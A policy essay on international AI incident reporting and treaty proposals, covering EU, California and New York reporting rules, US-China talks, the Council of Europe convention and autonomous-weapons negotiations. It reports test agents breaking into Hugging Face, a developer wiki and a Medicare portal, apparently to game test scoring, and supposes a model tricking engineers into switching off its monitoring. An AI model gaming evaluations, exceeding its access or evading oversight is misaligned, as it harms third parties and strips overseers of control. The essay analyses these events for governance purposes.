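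Suppose an internal model tricks its developer's engineers into switching off its monitoring, and they notice before anything else happens. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it in California, and in New York once that state's law is in force. Under the Code, it looks more like a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories should mention relevant near misses when they report a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a reporting deadline.

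The attack on Hugging Face resembles the first example. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the EU Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One possible reason is that the Act focuses on models on the EU market. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If an attack involved only unreleased models, a company would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

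SB 53 is a poor fit for the attack. Nobody died, and the evaluation was designed to test whether agents could exploit software, so lawyers could dispute whether the fourth category applied. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* had already criticised SB 53's high threshold for harm.

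### Who found the 2026 incidents?

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI established only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

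Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. It believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, which published its own investigation in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The two explanations suggest different precautions, such as hiding the answers or hiding the scoring, so it was useful to have more than one investigator. But no law gave METR a right to OpenAI's records.

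Outsiders also found the German case. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results, links and hints for later agents on DseWiki, a site for software developers. Some also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Four researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when it did so.

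Reporting was slower in the Australian case. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agents gained access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach, which does not help if that organisation hasn't noticed it.

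On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three breaches that happened during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. The next day Commission officials said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both told them privately about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no dates, so we can't tell whether the companies met the Code's five-day limit. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches, but Meta didn't sign the Code and isn't bound by its deadlines.

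| Incident | Who found it | Who heard, and when | Who investigated from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | The public on 16 July; the Commission by 31 July | Hugging Face and METR, among others |
| DseWiki, May to July | Four researchers | The Commission, by early September | The same researchers |
| Medicare portal, June | Known to OpenAI in August | The Australian government, 10 September | None known |
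| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | The Commission, before publication on 30 July | None known |

These cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, because we know only about incidents that somebody noticed and made public. OpenAI did not file a formal report in at least one other case, an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI broke the rule.

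### Could governments promise to warn one another?

A duty to warn the affected country seems ready for a treaty. None of the reporting duties in the EU, California or New York specifically requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into that government's computers. The Australian case shows why such a duty would be useful, and the nuclear convention shows that governments can agree to one without settling every technical question.

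The treaty could avoid the nuclear convention's vague trigger by requiring a government to tell another country whenever it learns that an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered computers there without permission, however small the damage. A developer can usually confirm unauthorised access from its records sooner than it can estimate the harm.

This low threshold would produce more notices, but probably not too many to handle. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If six developers each had 80 such incidents a year and every one affected another country, there would be 480 notices a year, or about nine a week. Governments would need a rule for grouping events, or the German wiki alone could produce thousands of notices. The Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report.

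Each government would need a contact point staffed day and night. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, so this is plausible even between rivals. A country with no AI developers could receive warnings through a contact point with a small staff, just as countries without reactors receive nuclear warnings.

A treaty's reporting deadline should account for how quickly an attack can end. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 60 hours, so a report filed within New York's 72-hour limit could still have arrived after the attack was over. California's 15-day limit would be far too long. A treaty could require a call within 24 hours while an attack continues, followed by a written notice within a few days.

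A government can warn other governments about an AI incident only if its developers tell it what happened. The United States has no federal law that requires them to. California may send the reports it receives under SB 53 to the federal government, but that law would leave many breaches unreported. The federal government could ask companies to report voluntarily, but it would then be promising other governments information that it had no legal right to obtain. For this duty, the missing domestic rule is a real obstacle, but a short statute could remove it, and the government would not need years of enforcement before taking on the duty.

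Confidentiality rules would also need some changes. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU, which the treaty could provide. A basic warning would not need to contain trade secrets anyway.

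Governments would almost certainly exclude their own deliberate hacking from reporting, and a dishonest government could hide an accident behind that exception. The nuclear convention has a similar weakness with weapons. Still, most of the known 2026 cases involved companies that were willing to disclose what had happened, though sometimes slowly.

### How serious was it, and who gets to look?

Governments can warn each other without a severity scale. The nuclear convention came into force in 1986, four years before the IAEA introduced its seven-level scale for nuclear events. Early ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima at level 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident at 7.

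Such a scale would be harder to design for AI. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but it would rank near the top of a scale based on loss of control, because hundreds of agents worked together to break into a real company without instructions from any person. Governments could reasonably want to know both how much damage an incident did and how much control was lost, but they have not agreed on how to combine the two.

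A binding right to investigate is also premature. An aircraft leaves wreckage in the country where it crashes, but much of the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's servers. Australia could examine the logs of its own portal, but it would need OpenAI's records in the United States to find out why the agents went there. It isn't obvious which state would lead an inquiry either, because an agent could run in a data centre in one country, belong to a company in a second and damage a computer in a third.

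Few governments have a body that could investigate AI incidents. Even the EU's AI Office has had its powers only since August, and they may not cover accidents during testing. A treaty could at least require developers to preserve their records after an incident, so that the evidence still exists if governments later agree on who may see it.

Aviation's separation of safety investigations from blame would also be difficult to copy. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the law. In the United States, California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company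 for a problem every major developer has found.

The suit may be justified, but it gives other companies a reason to disclose less. Complete immunity would be a poor solution because a careless company could protect itself by filing a report. Aviation avoids some of this conflict by having separate bodies investigate and punish. Few governments have yet done this for AI.

### Why can't we compare the numbers yet?

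Nobody has reliable figures on how often loss-of-control incidents happen. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 when the state sued, but had admitted to more than 80 when questioned by investigators. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The totals could differ because OpenAI withheld cases, counted different things, or both.

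Even if every developer used the same definition of an incident, the totals could be misleading. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely and finds 90 of the incidents, while the other finds 10. If both report honestly, the more careful company appears nine times as dangerous. A government that fined companies by the number of incidents they reported would encourage them to monitor less closely.

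There is no agreed way to calculate a rate of AI incidents, as aviation statisticians do by dividing accidents by the number of flights. An AI agent may run for a few seconds or several days, and one test may start a thousand of them. Official figures are only beginning to appear, with California's first annual summary of incidents due on 1 January 2027 and New York's in 2028. Both will combine the reports and leave out company names. If they also leave out how many agents the companies ran and how closely they monitored them, other governments won't be able to tell whether a higher total means more accidents or better detection.

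## What have governments accepted and refused on AI, and what are they being asked to sign?

No treaty yet requires governments to test frontier models or to warn one another about AI incidents. Governments have adopted one binding treaty on AI, which concerns human rights and is not yet in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they published no legal text. Two months later, governments meeting in Geneva declined to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Several researchers have proposed much more demanding treaties on frontier AI, but they disagree about how much domestic regulation governments must have before they sign.

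### A binding treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped write it over two years.

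Parties must ensure that the development and use of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must prevent people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions and have rules on transparency, such as labels on AI-generated content. If a ministry uses AI to screen benefit claims, for instance, a claimant whose rights it violates must be able to complain.

Article 16 of the convention also requires parties to identify, assess and reduce the risks, with stricter measures where harm is more severe or more likely. It calls for testing before first use, but only "where appropriate". Parties report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and no court can rule on whether they have done enough. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention is high in legal force but low in precision and delegation, much like the 1985 ozone convention.

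The Council of Europe convention's duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party to address the risks but lets it choose how. A party can apply the convention's main chapters to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to declarations in the Dutch government's record of the convention. The EU declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies through its own AI Act.

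Article 3 also says that a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.

### Why does it create no duty specific to frontier models?

The convention does not mention frontier or general-purpose models, set a threshold for computing power or list dangerous capabilities. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* describes it as technology-neutral, which should help it stay relevant as AI changes. But the same general wording applies to a benefits system and to a model that can break into computer networks, and each government decides whether testing either one is "appropriate".

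Frontier developers are also mostly private companies that build models for themselves, so they fall under the part of the convention that gives governments a choice. The convention excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a case like the Australian one, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a government data portal. It would be harder to apply to a test that revealed a dangerous ability but affected nobody outside the company.

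### Who has ratified it?

In late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, it would take effect on 1 July.

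The signatories differ widely in regulatory experience. The United States signed in September 2024 with no federal law on frontier AI. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and planned to review its legislation afterwards, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Its justice minister particularly welcomed that the convention lets states adapt the measures to their own legal systems.

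The EU, the only party to have ratified the convention, already had a detailed law, the AI Act. This fits the idea that experience at home makes governments more willing to commit. On Downs and colleagues' explanation, which fits at least as well, the EU could ratify because the convention required little that the AI Act did not already require. One ratification is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and other signatories may just need more time.

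### What did the United States and China agree to in September?

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and both governments published accounts of the summit. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They would also hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

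The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the subject "SI", for "super intelligence", where China called it "AI". It also said the leaders had agreed to use the new name.

Neither account explained how the channel would work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement "light on details". *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that on 3 October the United States was still planning to propose an emergency notification system. The leaders seem to have agreed to have a channel and left its design for later.

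Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises. He said the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange would be useful because Chinese regulators have years of experience in checking what chatbots write, and American evaluators know more about testing for dangerous capabilities. But it would not oblige either government to test anything. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

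### What did Shenzhen add?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

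China's account was more general. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi had called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention a specific agreement on military decisions. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

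Bessent's two sentences also set different standards. The first covers "any" military decision, and the second only "major" actions. If software chose to attack a single truck, it would violate the first standard but perhaps not the second. A commander who launched a hundred drones and let them pick their own targets would have been "involved", but much less than one who approved each strike. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

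Trump's remarks make it hard to tell how much further he would go. After the summit, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology.

### What would the channel need?

The governments have not publicly defined an "incident" or said who will answer at each end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The governments would also need to settle how soon after an incident one must warn the other, and what the other may ask.

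These details matter most when one side suspects an attack. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and entered the computers of a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks a hotline could help, but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning sent before the other side found the agents would probably be more believable than an explanation afterwards.

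No published text suggests that the United States and China meant to create legal duties, so the channel is best understood as soft law. But rivals can make this kind of promise by treaty. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

Lack of experience does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Both governments could staff a telephone line, though Washington would need a law to make companies report to it. The two governments are also competing hard. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the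 foreseeable future".

### The United Nations: a panel and a dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member. The panel's 40 experts assess research but cannot make rules.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything substantial.

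Governments disagree partly because some have worried that "safety" would be used as a reason to keep them out. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024. She told podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether safety rules would block their access to AI. She thinks governments now agree more about the need to manage AI's risks, but a treaty that offered these countries only restrictions would probably raise the same worry.

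### Who refused binding rules on autonomous weapons?

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human control. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly inhumane weapons, such as blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

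Before the parties met in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching such negotiations. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones, while the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that governments did not commit to binding rules, though Mother Jones adds that they can still propose them. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

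Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that a machine should not decide whom to kill and that nobody may be accountable if it kills the wrong person. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that these weapons can be unpredictable. It wants to ban their use against people and limit their use against military targets. Opponents want more freedom to develop the weapons, and the United States has long argued that the laws of war already apply to them.

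### Was it inexperience or military interest?

The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy is internal rather than statutory, but it has given American officials more than a decade of practice in reviewing such weapons, so inexperience is a poor explanation for American opposition to a treaty. Many of the governments that wanted a treaty have never had such a weapon to review.

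Military interest fits the countries' positions better. The United States, Israel and Russia make these technologies and have used AI in recent wars, so a ban could take away something they value. Panama and Ireland would give up very little. The countries with a lot to give up were what Sprinz and Vaahtoranta call draggers. The United States could give up biological weapons in 1969 partly because its generals saw little use for them, but armies are already using AI in drones.

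Interest may not be the whole explanation. A government could support human control in principle but doubt that it could catch a rival who cheated. Whether a drone needs an operator may depend on its software, which an army can change after an inspection. Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. A person chooses the target, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether such a weapon is autonomous.

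American officials also supported the principle but opposed negotiating a legal duty. On 20 November Bessent praised the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, and the Geneva talks ended the next day without the negotiations on binding rules that his government opposed. An oral understanding with one rival leaves each government free to decide what "involved" means, whereas a treaty would let other states dispute its interpretation.

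The supporters could negotiate without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most states eventually joined the resulting ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put some pressure on the countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

### What do the proposed treaties assume at home?

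Proposals for frontier AI treaties range from requiring governments to regulate companies at home to limiting how large a model anyone may train. They also differ in how much each government would need to have in place.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national law. Companies would have to tell their government about a very large training run before starting it. Later, they would also need to have the risks assessed beforehand, and in time a regulator might have to approve the run and then the release. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answered too slowly might be working on a training run the company had not reported.

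An international agency would then make these national systems more alike and monitor them, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves.

The chip agreement could give importing countries a strong reason to regulate. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment controlled by the main nuclear suppliers' group has six to 59 makers. But chips would be hard to use to pressure the United States, which designs most of the advanced ones. The pressure on China may also weaken. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American H200 chips they could buy as they tried to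 build their own, though he thought they were many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which AI development could continue unless audits found unacceptable risks. AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and revise it as needed. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check a developer's security and management.

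This would require skilled testers and a legal right to examine models, but not a long record of fining companies. Schwab and colleagues' survey showed that many governments lack the testers, the legal right, or both. The treaty would also depend heavily on tests that are still unreliable for some of the most serious risks.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a treaty among NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising it, such as progress in AI safety research and plans for coping with large job losses.

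| Proposal | Main promise | What a government needs at home |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulate frontier training and accept international monitoring | A regulator that can inspect data centres and stop a training run |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audit models above a computing threshold | A testing body with access to models, plus qualified auditors |
| Finke | Keep training below a fixed limit for five years | A way to find large training runs and legal power to stop them |

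### How would a temporary limit work?

Finke's plan reverses the order of the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments agreed to study the ozone layer and left the limits on chemicals for later. Finke would impose the limit first and later settle the terms for relaxing it, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

The parties would have to agree to the new organisation's conditions. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke gives governments this control because some will worry more about AI than others, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too strict or too lax. But a government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties might be enough, which would make it harder for one government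 to block agreement.

A party could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building would be free of the limit at about the time the data centre was ready. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would make the notice period too long.

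AI would keep improving under the limit, because developers would keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit after five years would be as capable as one trained with 32 times the limit at the start. The parties might have to lower the limit to keep it equally strict, even if companies expected them to loosen it.

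A government could accept Finke's limit without having tested a model. It would have to count chips and measure training runs, which is simpler than judging whether a model can deceive people. But the limit could hurt a leading AI country far more than an audit would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes technical infrastructure to block training runs above a critical threshold. If governments trusted such controls, they would rely less on one another's regulators, but somebody would still have to build, install and inspect the controls.

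### National rules first, or a treaty first?

People who want national rules first can point out that treaties usually bind companies only through national law. A government that commits to auditing models but has no auditors would be in breach, or would have to count a questionnaire as an audit. Many parties to the Cartagena Protocol still lack full biosafety laws.

National rules also let governments learn in stages. Under Belfield's plan, a regulator could spend a few years reading companies' notices before it had to approve or refuse a training run. It would find out which information was useful while its mistakes still had fairly minor consequences. Belfield expects the international institutions to take years or decades to build.

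But national rules do not always get stricter. In September 2024 Belfield described frontier regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. In January 2025 Trump revoked the American executive order on which that description partly relied. By December 2026 the US federal government had only a voluntary accord, and British testing was also voluntary. A plan that depends on good laws being in place everywhere could therefore take a very long time.

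Competition is one reason for this. A government may hesitate to slow its own companies if foreign rivals can continue, so each government may reasonably wait for the others. A treaty could bind them all at once. The same problem discouraged national laws against foreign bribery, although the United States acted first.

The other argument for a treaty first is speed. Finke thinks a framework without limits, like the 1985 ozone convention, would be too slow for AI. If models improve greatly every year, a regulator that spends five years learning about their risks may end up understanding systems that are no longer in use.

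But diplomacy is also slow. The Council of Europe convention demands little, yet work on it began in 2022 and it was not in force by late 2026. The weapons talks have gone on since 2014. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in Geneva. A treaty-first plan saves time only if the main powers want an agreement badly enough to finish it quickly.

Governments can also write a domestic law and negotiate a treaty at the same time. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and was still negotiating the Act when talks on the convention began. It signed the convention about a month after the Act entered into force. Each set of negotiators could learn from the other, and neither had to wait for years of enforcement. This is harder for the United States, where Congress has not passed a law that negotiators could use as a starting point.

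### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The obvious precedent is Chernobyl, after which governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months. The discovery of the ozone hole also made a treaty more urgent.

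Within three months of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed on their channel, and American companies had signed the White House accord. The timing suggests that the year's incidents helped bring about these agreements, though we can't be sure. Both agreements were voluntary. Embarrassing incidents may be enough to produce soft law, while a treaty would require a much worse one.

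A worse crisis might not lead governments to accept binding rules either. The UN counted 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of them, and some of the drones were partly autonomous. The Geneva talks still ended without binding rules. If an AI system damaged another country's power grid, that country's government might suspect an attack and race to build better weapons instead of negotiating.

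Governments have also signed demanding treaties without a sudden disaster, including the WTO's patent agreement and the convention on foreign bribery. So Chatham House's argument is more convincing about how quickly governments can agree a treaty than about whether they can agree one. Even after Chernobyl, negotiators had voluntary guidelines to start from. Governments that expect an AI crisis to change minds would do well to have a draft treaty ready, along with agreed definitions and people who know how to use them.
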